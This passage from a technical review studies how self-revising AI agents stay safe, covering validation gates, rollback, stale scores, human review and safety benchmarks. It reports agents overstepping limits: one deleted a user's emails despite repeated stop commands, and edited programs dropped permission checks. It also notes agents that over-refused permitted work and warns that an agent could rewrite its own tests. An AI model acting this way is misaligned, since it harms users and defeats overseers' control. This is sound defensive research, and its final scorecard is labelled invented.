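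Then the service introduces delegated permission, which makes the agent's right to act depend on another person's. If that person loses permission, the agent loses it too, but the version number on the agent's own token stays the same. Because the number hasn't changed, the agent reuses its stored answer and continues to act without permission. The original program still works correctly because it checks permission every time.

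In 72 runs, Zhang and colleagues introduced changes of this kind after four rounds of editing. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 became unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to stop doing permitted work instead, and Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct. The tests count both kinds of error, so a program can't pass by refusing everything.

### The gate and the keep rule

In each round, called a generation, the editing model writes two new programs, u₁ and u₂. The gate tests them together with the current program, w_(g−1), and collects those that pass:

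A_g = { w in {w_(g−1), u₁, u₂} : w passes the tests at generation g }

The keep rule then decides what runs next:

w_g = the best program in A_g, if any program passed
w_g = w_(g−1), if none did

The second line keeps the current program when none of the three candidates is good enough. The current program is one of those candidates, so the rule leaves it running even though it failed too.

Rejected programs often went back into use when the editing model was weak. After full testing had begun in one set of 198 runs, an unsafe program was still active in 346 generations. Each time, the gate had rejected all three candidates and the keep rule had reactivated the rejected program. Qwen3 Coder, a model with 30 billion parameters, accounted for 345 of the 346 generations.

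Stronger models also sometimes fail to produce a repair. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 42 failed programs and looked at each model's first two attempts to fix them. In 14 of the 84 cases, both attempts failed. The keep rule left all 14 agents unsafe. Falling back to the original program made all 14 safe, but this was expected because the researchers had started every run from a program they knew to be correct.

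### Scores from before the change

Some self-improving systems store every version they have tried with its test score, and pick the best one from this archive. However, a version's score may no longer be accurate if conditions have changed since the test.

Zhang and colleagues used parts of two systems, OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, in 48 runs and changed the permission rules after the eighth edit. In 22 of the runs, the system kept choosing an unsafe program until the hundredth edit, even though each archive contained a correct one. In one of these, the editing model wrote the faulty program at the third edit and correct ones at the ninth and thirteenth. The faulty program kept its old score of about 0.108 and remained the top-ranked program, although it would have scored zero under the new tests.

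In a second version of the experiment, the software retested everything in the archive after the twentieth edit and replaced the old scores. The table compares the two versions at the sixtieth edit. The independent tests use combinations of events that were not shown to the editing model or used in selection.

| 48 runs, after 60 edits | Unsafe, original tests | Fully correct, original tests | Unsafe, independent tests | Fully correct, independent tests |
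|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores kept | 22 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
| Scores refreshed | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |

Refreshing the scores also made the agents more useful. With the old scores, 19 of the 48 programs did nothing forbidden but failed to complete their permitted work.

The problem appeared with more than one model. All 22 unsafe programs came from the 24 runs that GPT-5.6 Sol edited. On a separate task built around Casbin, a real program for enforcing access rules, old scores left 12 of 24 runs unsafe, and there the problem appeared with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

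A refresh can't fix the kind of error behind the three failures on the independent tests. One program stored a separate answer for each request but a single version number for all of them. When it rechecked request A, it updated the number, which made its outdated answer for request B look current. The original tests never mixed requests, so retesting didn't catch the error.

It also matters whether the software tests the program in use or only the one the editing model starts from. In the 72 earlier runs, requiring the starting program to pass the current tests did not change which program ran, and 22 runs stayed unsafe. Requiring the program in use to pass them reduced that number to zero. A fallback version also has to pass the current tests, not just the old ones. When Zhang and colleagues took the most recent program in each run that had passed all the old tests, 20 of the 72 were unsafe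 under the new rules, and another 15 failed in other ways.

In another 24 runs, a new requirement made every stored program invalid, including the original, so the only safe choice was to pause the agent until the editing model produced a program that passed. This took one round in 23 runs and two rounds in the other, so the pauses were short.

### Which version to repair

While a safe version runs, the editing model still has to write a better one, and it can edit either the failed program or the original. Three weaker models tried both approaches on the same 42 failures, working for six rounds with full information about what had gone wrong. At the end, 14 agents were still unsafe when the models had edited the failed program, compared with one when they had edited the original.

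A failed program may mislead the editing model because its faulty shortcut looks like part of the design. The advantage of editing the original program instead nearly disappeared with stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol left no agent unsafe either way, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 left one unsafe only when it edited the failed program. Fallback left no agent unsafe with any of the models, and it also protected the agent during the repair.

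### What the safeguards cost

In the largest experiment, Zhang and colleagues followed 288 starting points for twelve generations using three weaker editing models. The savings are relative to the cost of running the original program.

| Rules for editing and selection | Unsafe at the end | Fully correct | Running cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the current program, full tests from generation 4 | 65 | 193 | 60.9% |
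| Edit the original program, full tests from generation 4 | 10 | 269 | 47.9% |
| Software that blocks forbidden actions as they happen | 0 | 253 | 47.9% |
| Rollback to a version that passes current tests | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |
| Full tests from the start | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |
| Full tests and rollback | 0 | 288 | 42.8% |

The safeguards therefore gave up less than a third of the savings. Some of those lost savings weren't real, because they came from skipping necessary permission checks. In the consent tasks, where most of the failures occurred, 60 of the 61 changes from safe to unsafe also lowered the cost.

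The figure of over 43% is high for two reasons. First, the researchers had put redundant checks in half of the original programs, which made savings easy to find. In the experiment with refreshed scores, the median saving was 47.9% compared with a redundant program but about 17% compared with one that asked once per request. Second, the figure leaves out the cost of testing. Testing costs more than it saves if each version handles only one batch of work before the next revision. With 100 batches per version, the total cost, including testing, is 35% to 37% below the original.

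### From program code to written instructions

Several of these findings should apply to written lessons too, because the software around the agent makes the faulty decision. Whether the agent is revising a program or a written lesson, the keep rule goes wrong whenever the current version is among those that failed, and an old score is misleading whenever conditions have changed since the test.

The rule about open files could fail in this way. It works as long as the video editor keeps its files open. If an update made the editor read each clip and then close it, the check would find nothing, and the agent would delete a project that somebody is working on. In a playbook like ACE's, the unchanged rule would still have a good record, with four helpful marks from before the update and perhaps one harmful mark from after it.

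Other findings transfer less well. An instruction works through a model that may follow it on one run and overlook it on the next, so a single pass proves little. If a lesson leads to a harmful action in a share p of the relevant runs, the chance that it gets through n test runs without being caught is:

(1 − p)^n

If a lesson does harm in 5% of runs, the chance that it does none in 24 test runs is 0.95²⁴, or about 29%. To have a 95% chance of catching a lesson that does harm in 1% of runs, the software would need 299 runs. That many runs is practical for a simulated folder but hardly practical for a long task on a real company's systems, so testing a lesson before it takes effect can't be the only protection against rare and serious harm.

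The original version is also a less safe fallback for written instructions. In the experiments it was correct by design, but the disk agent's original instructions allowed the accident, so restoring them would bring back the fault. Restarting from the original prompt would also discard every good lesson along with the bad one. If the instructions are kept as a playbook of separate entries, the software can instead remove the suspect entry and have the model write a new one without seeing the old wording. This might capture some of the benefit of editing the original, though the experiments did not test it.

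In Zhang and colleagues' one test with text, GPT and GLM models acted as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, and repeatedly revised their own workflow notes and their choice of which earlier messages to read. Over six rounds, the success rate changed by between −2.8 and +2.2 percentage points under four sets of rules, and chance could explain every change. The researchers also gave the agents saved conversations in which the customer withdrew consent, and asked them for their next action. When four exchanges on other matters followed the withdrawal, the agents proposed a forbidden change in 42 of 224 cases before the revisions and 40 of 224 after.

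The agents had a safety problem, but revising their notes neither caused nor fixed it. Because the revisions added no new harm, the test can't show whether checking them beforehand or undoing them afterward would have worked. The percentages from the code experiments shouldn't be applied to playbooks, but the reasoning about which version to run still applies.

### A procedure for revising instructions

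For an agent with access to real files, that reasoning leads to roughly the following procedure, which no study has tested as a whole.

1. **Divide the text.** The agent may edit its own lessons. It may not edit the designer's safety rules, its permissions, the tests or the rules for approval, and the software stores these where the agent has no write access. Otherwise an agent that keeps failing a test could "learn" to change the test.
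2. **Record what each lesson depends on.** Every lesson is a separate entry with a date, the failure behind it and the conditions it assumes. For the rule about open files, one condition is that programs keep their files open while they use them.
3. **Compare the old and new text on the same tasks.** The set includes the original failure, ordinary permitted work and requests that the agent should refuse, because harmless lessons can weaken refusals. Each task runs several times. The new text must fix the failure without more unsafe actions and without a real loss of permitted work. This asks for more than Sentry, which stores a lesson once the agent has recovered, and it resembles the replay that AutoSpec uses for its rules.
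4. **Choose what runs if no revision passes.** If the current text still passes, it stays. If it fails too, the software looks for a stored version that passes today's tests. If there isn't one, it suspends the affected kind of action, such as deletion, and lets the agent continue with other work.
5. **Retest when conditions change.** A new model, a new tool, a software update or a change in permissions should set off a retest of the whole archive, and so should any accident. Since nobody notices every change, the software also needs to retest on a schedule.
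6. **Ask a person about anything that loosens control.** That includes a lesson that removes a check, widens a permission or allows an action that can't be undone, as well as the deletion of an existing safety lesson.

Testing a revision takes time, and the agent needs instructions to follow in the meantime. After a serious accident, the software could immediately suspend the type of action involved, then lift the suspension when a tested lesson is ready. Because the suspension is temporary, it can't become a lasting ban on something the agent should be allowed to do.

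Rolling back an agent's instructions to an earlier version doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as deleting a folder. The agent may also have already drawn further lessons from the bad one. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that carry information from one session to the next, describes rollback as the rarest capability. The survey considers whether a system can undo the decisions and later notes that came from a bad entry, as well as the entry itself.

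### Revisions without a gate

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) describes an experiment with a system that skips most of these steps. A harness is the software around the model, including its system prompt, its tools and the code that selects what the model reads. Four models each started with a 49-line harness. In each of five rounds, each model worked through 60 tasks from five benchmarks, read the complete records and then rewrote its harness.

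The software accepted a new version of the harness without comparing its scores with the old version's. It checked only that the model had edited nothing outside the harness and had not added too many lines, and that the new version could complete a trial task with a mock model. If an update failed, the old version stayed in place and the model got a repair session before it tried again.

Under these rules, GPT-5.6 Sol's average on held-out tasks rose from 55.7% to 60.6%, while the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna's fell from 46.5% to 37.2%. Luna's first revision added code that deleted old messages when the conversation grew long, and this code sometimes deleted the user's request. When that happened, the agent kept inspecting its surroundings until time ran out. Luna read the long, repetitive records, concluded that the agent was wasting effort on useless attempts, and cut the history the agent kept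 from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over the next three revisions.

As in the meeting-room example, the wrong diagnosis strengthened the evidence for itself, but here the agent was failing more and more visibly. Comparing the old and new versions on the same tasks would probably have caught the nine-point drop.

A gate protects only the kinds of work that its tests include, so it might not have caught a mistake by GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger model. When the model moved on to tasks from a new field, Xu mixed in 20 old tasks that it had already solved, so that it wouldn't lose earlier skills. In its last revision, the model added a rule that made one kind of task on the benchmark GAIA2 impossible, and its GAIA2 score fell from 47 to 38. None of the 20 old tasks was of that kind.

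Xu kept the safeguards against cheating in parts of the system that the model couldn't edit. Xu advises anyone who deploys such an agent to do the same and to review the agent's changes before using them.

### Waiting for more than one failure

Leaving instructions unchanged also has risks. At Alibaba, the factual accuracy of a live service that answers questions about sport fell from 88% to 75% in eight weeks while its instructions stayed largely fixed. The season had ended, so users asked different questions, and the databases kept changing. In *Sports Agent*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the system they built in response, which revises its system prompt and its skills for particular kinds of question.

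The system never edits its instructions because of a single failure. A model diagnoses each failure and proposes a repair. The system holds the proposal until enough separate cases support it, and discards it if that takes too long. A rule for the general system prompt needs support from several types of question, so that a problem with career statistics doesn't lead to a rule for all questions. When the agent ignored an existing rule, the system makes no edit, since writing the rule again wouldn't help.

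A proposal with enough support then goes through these steps:

1. A second model audits the edit for unsupported claims, overly broad rules and copied examples.
2. The software runs the old and new instructions on the same questions and compares the results.
3. It combines the edits that pass and tests them together on separate questions, since two good edits can conflict.
4. It accepts the new version only if the gain is larger than the normal variation in scores. Otherwise the old version stays.

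In one case, the agent was asked whether the basketball player James Harden had travelled to China with his team. It found no information and answered that he had not. This and similar failures led to a general rule to state what the evidence doesn't cover, and the average score on the separate questions rose from 65.3 to 71.1.

Tidying up has a different test. If every change had to improve the score, the system could never remove a redundant rule, and the text would only grow. So a shorter version has to satisfy only:

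score(shorter version) ≥ score(current version) − ε

where ε is the normal variation in scores. Rules that the agent hasn't used for a long time become dormant instead of being deleted, which protects advice about rare situations. For safety this seems right, because the rule that prevents a yearly disaster will look unused for most of the year.

Across 30 rounds of revision, the overall score rose by 10.8 points. That gain came from the whole process, so it doesn't show how much the waiting contributed. The separate questions were also used to choose the edits, so the gains in individual cases look somewhat larger than they would on new questions.

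Waiting for several failures suits a service whose typical mistake is a wrong statistic, but not an agent that can delete a database, since the second and third failures would each destroy another one. For that agent, one confirmed accident should be enough to suspend the action, even if a permanent rule needs more evidence. The software could look for that evidence in a simulation, much as Chen and colleagues resubmit a question in new sessions to see whether a factual error recurs.

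### Human review of every rule

In *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, Aggarwal and Ghalaty (2026) of Microsoft describe coding agents that read a shared instruction file at the start of every session. People decide which lessons become rules in that file. When a reviewer finds a mistake in an agent's code, an engineer judges whether the same mistake could plausibly happen elsewhere. If so, the lesson becomes a rule after that single mistake, with a note of the review comment that prompted it.

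Over four weeks, the file grew from 5 general rules to 18. By the end, it also contained more than 15 coding standards and a checklist that the agent goes through before submitting its work. Of the 18 rules, 7 came from human reviewers, 4 from automated reviewers, 4 from the agent's own analysis and 3 from failures in live systems.

Aggarwal and Ghalaty tracked nine kinds of mistake and saw none of them again after adding a rule for each. They count 74 exposures, which is the number of sessions that followed each rule, summed over the nine rules. But there were only 11 sessions in total, and the count includes every later session, whether or not the agent could have made the mistake in it. Some of those sessions were spent reviewing other people's code or investigating outages. Aggarwal and Ghalaty also note that they had no comparison group. The result is encouraging, but it is a small observation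 from one team.

The study reports one conflict between rules. Rule 1 required the agent to close every resource of a certain type after use, but Rule 8 prohibited it from closing one resource of that type because another part of the system manages that resource. An engineer noticed the contradiction during a code review, and the team narrowed Rule 1. An automatic check at the start of each session looks for structural problems in the file, such as missing sections and outdated documents, so it would not catch two well-formed rules that contradict each other.

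Colleagues must approve changes to the shared file through a pull request, the usual way programmers propose a change. However, the study's data include only two committed versions of the file and "continuous local growth", so many rules seem to have taken effect on somebody's own machine before the rest of the team saw them. Human approval protects an agent only if the agent can't read the new text until someone has approved it.

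### Instruction files in everyday products

Today's personal and coding agents mostly leave it to the user to check revisions and undo bad ones. OpenClaw rereads its instruction files at every turn, so an agent's edit can take effect on the next turn without a test or anyone's approval. Claude Code at least keeps people's instructions separate from the model's notes, which makes the notes easier to review.

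An instruction that is never saved to a file is even easier to lose. When a conversation gets too long for the model to read, the software replaces older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. According to VelvetShark's guide *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass*, compaction can remove an instruction that exists only in the conversation, and this is the most common reason an agent seems to forget.

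Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described such a case in early 2026, in a statement quoted on Willison's weblog. She had asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to delete, but not to act until she said so. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and by her account the summary left out her instruction. The agent began deleting emails and continued even though she told it to stop several times within about three minutes.

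Her test on the small inbox had the same gap as the test suites in the experiments. It checked whether the agent would obey the instruction, but it was too short to trigger compaction, so it couldn't show whether the instruction would last. Tests of written lessons before they take effect therefore need to include some tasks long enough to fill the model's context window.

According to 3DTested's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, a secondary report, the agent later revised its own instructions by editing its memory file, whose contents survive compaction. An instruction stored there is harder to lose, but the agent may still overlook it. A small program that held every delete command until the user confirmed it would have protected the inbox even after the agent forgot what she had asked.

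## Measuring safety and adaptability together

A validation gate controls whether a single revision takes effect. Testing whether self-correction makes an agent safer and still leaves it able to do its work requires a larger test, and few studies so far have measured both safety and ability. SCOPE's benchmarks contained little that an agent could damage, and AutoSpec's replays of finished runs couldn't show how much work an agent would complete under the new rules. A convincing test would measure both in the same agent and compare it with agents that could have improved without learning anything.

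### Which agents to compare

The obvious comparison is with an agent that has the same model and tools but no lessons. Without it, testers might credit the lessons with something the model could already do. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, make this comparison in two ways. Their agents trade in simulated markets and store memories or skills between episodes:

gain from learning = score with lessons − score of an agent that never learned
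effect of the lessons = score with lessons − score of the same agent with its lessons switched off

If the lessons cause the gain, switching them off should lower the agent's score by about as much as it gained over an agent that never learned. This was true for a method called SkillBoost. Another method, SkillOpt, beat the agent that never learned by 0.76 points on new tasks similar to its practice tasks, but lost to it by 0.27 points on less similar ones. However, SkillOpt scored slightly higher across these tasks with its stored skill switched off, so its apparent gain may have been due to chance.

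A learning agent also uses extra computation, which might have helped just as much if spent on more attempts. *Hippo* (2026) reports that an agent without memory succeeded in 64.3% of its attempts on four simulated websites, but solved 73.6% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts. The paper therefore proposes that a self-revising method must beat direct retries that get the same feedback. If every attempt at every task had the same chance of success, the agent would have solved nearly all the tasks at least once in eight attempts. Most failures evidently recur on the same tasks, where lessons can help in ways that retries don't.

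When an agent can retry harmful requests, testers should count every attempt, because a safe second attempt doesn't undo harm done in the first. If an agent does harm in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 34% chance of doing harm at least once in eight attempts.

As a control, another agent should read unrelated text of the same length as the lessons, under the same heading. If its behaviour changes as much as the learning agent's, the advice in the lessons isn't the cause. Zhao and colleagues used padded instructions for a similar purpose.

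Giving one agent its raw logs also helps show whether reflection adds anything to experience. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests agents in unfamiliar environments, an agent running on Kimi K3 did better on all four measures with raw logs than with more elaborate methods. In one run, after a combination of ingredients failed, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 wrote a rule against many others, including one that would have worked.

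### Which tasks to score

| Tasks | False conclusion they prevent | Example for the disk agent |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks, some familiar in kind and some new | The agent has learned the work, when it has only memorised its practice tasks | Free space on a different laptop; tidy a photo archive |
| Harmful requests | The agent is safe because it does ordinary work carefully | Wipe the backups before an audit |
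| Harmless requests that look risky | The agent is safer, when it only refuses more | Erase a customer's data because she asked |
| Earlier tasks | The agent has improved overall, when it has lost old skills | Clear a browser cache, which it could do before |
| Tasks whose conditions changed after learning | The agent can adjust, when its rule worked only under the old conditions | Free space after an update that makes the editor close its files |

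In every set, testers should also count harmful actions that nobody asked for, like the one that destroyed the user's video project.

Practice scores can be very misleading. In *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026) stopped checking revisions on separate tasks. Their agent then got a perfect score on its practice tasks but scored 33 points lower on the test.

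The test for forgetting should also include the unchanged agent for comparison, because scores can fall even when there is nothing to forget. Lin and colleagues' agent without memory scored lower the second time it was tested on the same task in 23.6% of cases. With SkillOpt, scores fell in only 20.8% of cases, but the average fall was 5.6 points instead of 3.1, a difference that a simple count of forgotten tasks would have missed. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) tests for forgetting on tasks that the agent had solved before and that were not used to write the new lesson. It also runs a security test after learning and measures how many stored lessons are contradicted by later evidence.

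To test how agents adapt to changed conditions, Lin and colleagues gave each agent three episodes under one market rule, then two under a different one. They tested it under the new rule before it had seen any examples of that rule, after one example, and after two. After two examples, agents that wrote rules from single episodes seemed to have adjusted the most, but they did worse than the agent without memory on ordinary new tasks. Agents that waited for several episodes to agree did about as well as the agent without memory on new tasks but showed no sign of adjusting. One would expect this trade-off from waiting for more evidence, but none of the differences in adjustment was statistically reliable.

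A test of how an agent adapts to changed conditions should include restrictions that no longer apply as well as new dangers. If the company makes one folder a scratch area that anyone may empty, an agent that still asks before deleting anything in it hasn't adjusted.

### SEAGym

*SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) is a testing environment that covers much of the ability half of this design but does not measure safety. An agent works through batches of practice tasks and revises itself after each batch. After every full pass, the software freezes a copy of the agent and scores it on tasks that never feed into its revisions. Separate task sets measure progress during learning and performance on new tasks of the same kind, tasks from other fields, and the practice tasks themselves.

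In the main experiment, agents running DeepSeek-V4-Flash went through 80 practice tasks five times. The tasks were command-line jobs and questions in maths, physics, computing and engineering. The experiment compared ACE with TF-GRPO, which stores advice drawn from several attempts at the same task, and AHE, which edits the whole harness, including its code. The table converts the success rates into numbers of tasks solved before and after learning.

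| Method | Progress checks (35 tasks) | New tasks of the same kind (55) | Other fields (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHE | 14 → 20 | 22 → 27 | 18 → 23 |
| ACE | 13 → 14 | 17 → 19 | 18 → 20 |
| TF-GRPO | 11 → 17 | 17 → 19 | 21 → 19 |

TF-GRPO's large gain on the progress checks nearly disappeared on new tasks. The progress-check scores also make all three methods look better than they are, because the table shows the copy of each agent that did best on those checks. AHE has the best results, but its gain of 5 tasks in 55 is only about one standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. In four separate AHE runs, the same starting agent solved between 13 and 15 of the 35 progress tasks.

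AHE used about 660 million tokens on practice, enough for roughly 450 more attempts at tasks. A company with fewer than 450 tasks could have used those tokens to attempt each one a second time.

When the final AHE agent repeated the 80 practice tasks, it solved 43, up from 34. It had gained 13 tasks and lost 4. Chance might explain the losses, since an unchanged agent also fails some tasks it solved before. The final score doesn't show that the agent had almost stopped working after the fourth pass, when it solved only 6 tasks and 66 ended in software errors. Its own edits had put messages into a format that the rest of the program couldn't read, which a later edit repaired.

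Some edits stopped the agent from starting any task. In a run with batches of ten, AHE added a "max_interventions" setting to a configuration file, but the component that received it didn't accept it yet, so all ten tasks failed before the agent took a step. In a run with batches of forty, the file contained "max_repetitions" instead of the required "max_iterations", and all forty tasks failed, including 16 that the agent had been solving.

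An agent that can't start can't carry out a harmful request, so both of these broken agents would have had a perfect attack success rate of zero. Testers therefore need to report software errors separately from refusals and publish the completion rate with every safety score.

### SEABench

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) scores safety and completion on the same tasks. The agent is a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health and financial records. It first does five ordinary tasks and may revise its instructions, its handling of memory, or its tools. The software then switches revision off and gives the agent five tasks that it can complete safely but where its new habits might do harm. For example, one agent built a tool that removed private details only when asked, when it should have removed them by default.

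Across three models, learning raised completion of the later tasks from 35.7% to 47.2%. The learning agents behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests (43.9%), while the agents that hadn't learned did so in none.

The zero comes from how Das and colleagues chose the tests. They kept those that the non-learning agent had passed safely, and rewrote them up to five times in search of versions that only the learning agent failed. The 43.9% therefore proves that such failures exist, but it is almost no guide to how common they are. Across all the versions they tried, the learning agents failed 32% of the time and the non-learning agents 24%. Even this gap is probably wider than in ordinary work, because they rewrote the tests to find it.

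### How much the numbers prove

Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 17 of the 100 harmful browser requests in Zhao and colleagues' test before learning and 23 afterwards. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of requests in each test, the standard error of the difference is:

√[ (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n ] = √[ (0.17 × 0.83 + 0.23 × 0.77) / 100 ] ≈ 0.056

The rise of 6 points is about one standard error, so alone it is weak evidence that learning did harm. It doesn't rule out harm either, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 17, which would double the original rate. To show that learning did no harm, testers have to decide beforehand how large a rise they could tolerate, then run enough cases to rule out anything larger. Each test would need about 350 requests for a rise from 17% to 23% to reach two standard errors.

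This calculation treats the two tests as separate samples, but the agent got the same 100 requests both times. Testers can learn more by counting the requests on which its behaviour changed, much as Ji and colleagues did with their paired runs. If six requests went from safe to unsafe and none went the other way, a split this uneven would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. If 14 went from safe to unsafe and 8 from unsafe to safe, it would happen 29% of the time. Both cases give the same overall rates of 17% and 23%, so papers should report how many requests changed in each direction.

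All seven of Zhao and colleagues' models carried out more of the browser requests after learning. If the lessons had no effect and each model was equally likely to get better or worse, the chance of seven rises would be:

(1/2)⁷ = 1/128

That assumes the seven results are independent, but the models faced the same requests and the same judge, and four belong to the Qwen3 family. Counting that family once leaves four results and a chance of 1 in 16. The size of the increases is better evidence, since the other six models each rose by 11 to 14 points, roughly two standard errors.

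In the permission-cache experiments, none of the 48 programs with refreshed scores was unsafe on the original tests, but this could be luck. If the true rate were 6%, a sample of 48 would still contain no unsafe programs about 5% of the time, so 6% is roughly the upper limit. That limit applies only to the kind of test used, and different tests of the same 48 programs found three that were unsafe.

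Comparing an agent with three others on five sets of tasks takes 15 comparisons. If the comparisons are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 54%. Before they start, testers should name the few results they will base their conclusions on. They can also apply a correction for multiple comparisons, as Lin and colleagues did when they found no reliable adjustment to new rules.

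### Judges and repeated learning

Judge models make mistakes, and these can either hide a change in safety or create one. Let p be the true rate of unsafe behaviour, s the share of unsafe cases that the judge catches, and e the share of safe cases that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is:

ps + (1 − p)e

If the judge flags 90% of unsafe cases and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones for both agents, a real difference of 10 points between their unsafe rates appears as 8. The greater danger is that learning changes how the agent writes, which can change the judge's error rates. Suppose both agents are unsafe in 20% of cases, but the learning agent describes its precautions at length, and this halves the judge's false alarms. Its measured unsafe rate drops from 26% to 22%, although its behaviour is no safer.

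In SEABench, Kimi K2.5 judged all three models, including itself, and rewrote the tests. It gave its own agents the highest failure rate, so there is no sign that it favoured them, but a second judge would have been a useful check. Where possible, software should inspect what the agent changed. People should also label a random sample from each agent without knowing which agent it came from.

Testing one playbook thousands of times measures only that playbook. The same agent might write different lessons if it met its tasks in another order. If σ is the spread between playbooks, m the number of separately learned playbooks and n the number of test cases for each, the variance of the average is roughly:

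σ²/m + p(1 − p)/(mn)

Adding test cases reduces the error from the choice of cases, but not the error from differences between playbooks. If playbook scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, a test of one playbook has a standard error of at least 6 points. Testing five lowers that minimum to 2.7. Ji and colleagues ran Sentry five times with the tasks in different orders, and its WebShop reward varied by only 0.017 between runs, far less than its gain of about 0.3. Zheng and colleagues appear to have run most SEAGym settings once. They found that batches of 20 tasks worked well, while batches of 10 and 80 made the agent worse, but another run of each might change that ranking.

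### Whether the results apply to the strongest models

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, although other studies may have. The closest evidence comes from weaker models, and it is mixed.

In SEABench, GPT-5.6 Luna failed 30% of the selected tests, compared with 41% for Grok 4.3 and 61% for Kimi K2.5. Better models may fail less often because they write narrower lessons or ignore those that don't apply. But in SEAGym, GPT-5.4 had the highest starting scores of three models, and every revised harness made it do worse in other fields. It solved 31 of the 80 tasks with its original harness, 25 with the one it had revised itself, and 24 with the one revised with DeepSeek. A bad revision can lower a high score further than a low one, and a harness that suits one model can make another do worse. A company that changes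 its model therefore has to repeat the tests, even if it keeps every lesson.

Stronger models are also harder to test if they rarely do harm. Each test would need about 1,200 harmful requests, more than ten times as many as BrowserART contains, for a rise in the harm rate from 1% to 2% to reach two standard errors.

### An example scorecard

All the figures in this example are invented. The agent looks after files on office computers and writes itself a lesson after each failure. It learned from the same practice tasks five times, in different orders, and used each of the five resulting playbooks on a fifth of the test cases. The retrying agent used as many tokens as the learning agent used in practice and testing combined, and its harm figures cover all its attempts.

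| Invented result | Cases | No lessons | Plain retries | Unrelated text | With lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of task completed | 300 | 60% | 66% | 59% | 70% |
| New kinds of task completed | 200 | 41% | 44% | 40% | 43% |
| Harmful actions during those 500 tasks | 500 | 3.0% | 4.6% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| Harmful requests carried out | 400 | 12% | 16% | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, risky-looking requests refused | 200 | 9% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
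| Earlier tasks still solved | 150 | 92% | 96% | 90% | 94% |
| Tasks completed after conditions changed | 100 | 58% | 61% | 57% | 49% |
| Tasks that failed to start | 1,350 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lessons cut accidental damage from 15 tasks to 4, a drop of 2.2 points with a standard error of 0.9. On familiar work, the learning agent's 4-point lead over plain retries is about one standard error, so retries might complete as much. But retries caused more damage, so lessons are the better choice for that work.

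The agent carried out 72 of the 400 harmful requests with its lessons and 48 without them, a rise of 6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.5. Unrelated text had no such effect, so the content of the lessons is the likely cause. A single unlucky playbook doesn't explain the rise, because all five playbooks led to more harmful acts per 80 requests (11, 13, 14, 15 and 19) than the agent's average without lessons, which was just under 10.

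The 9-point drop after conditions changed has a standard error of 7 points, so it could be due to chance. Finding out would take about 250 tasks instead of 100. Before using this agent, the company should have the model accept or refuse each request without seeing the lessons, then test the agent on 400 new harmful requests and 150 more tasks with changed conditions.
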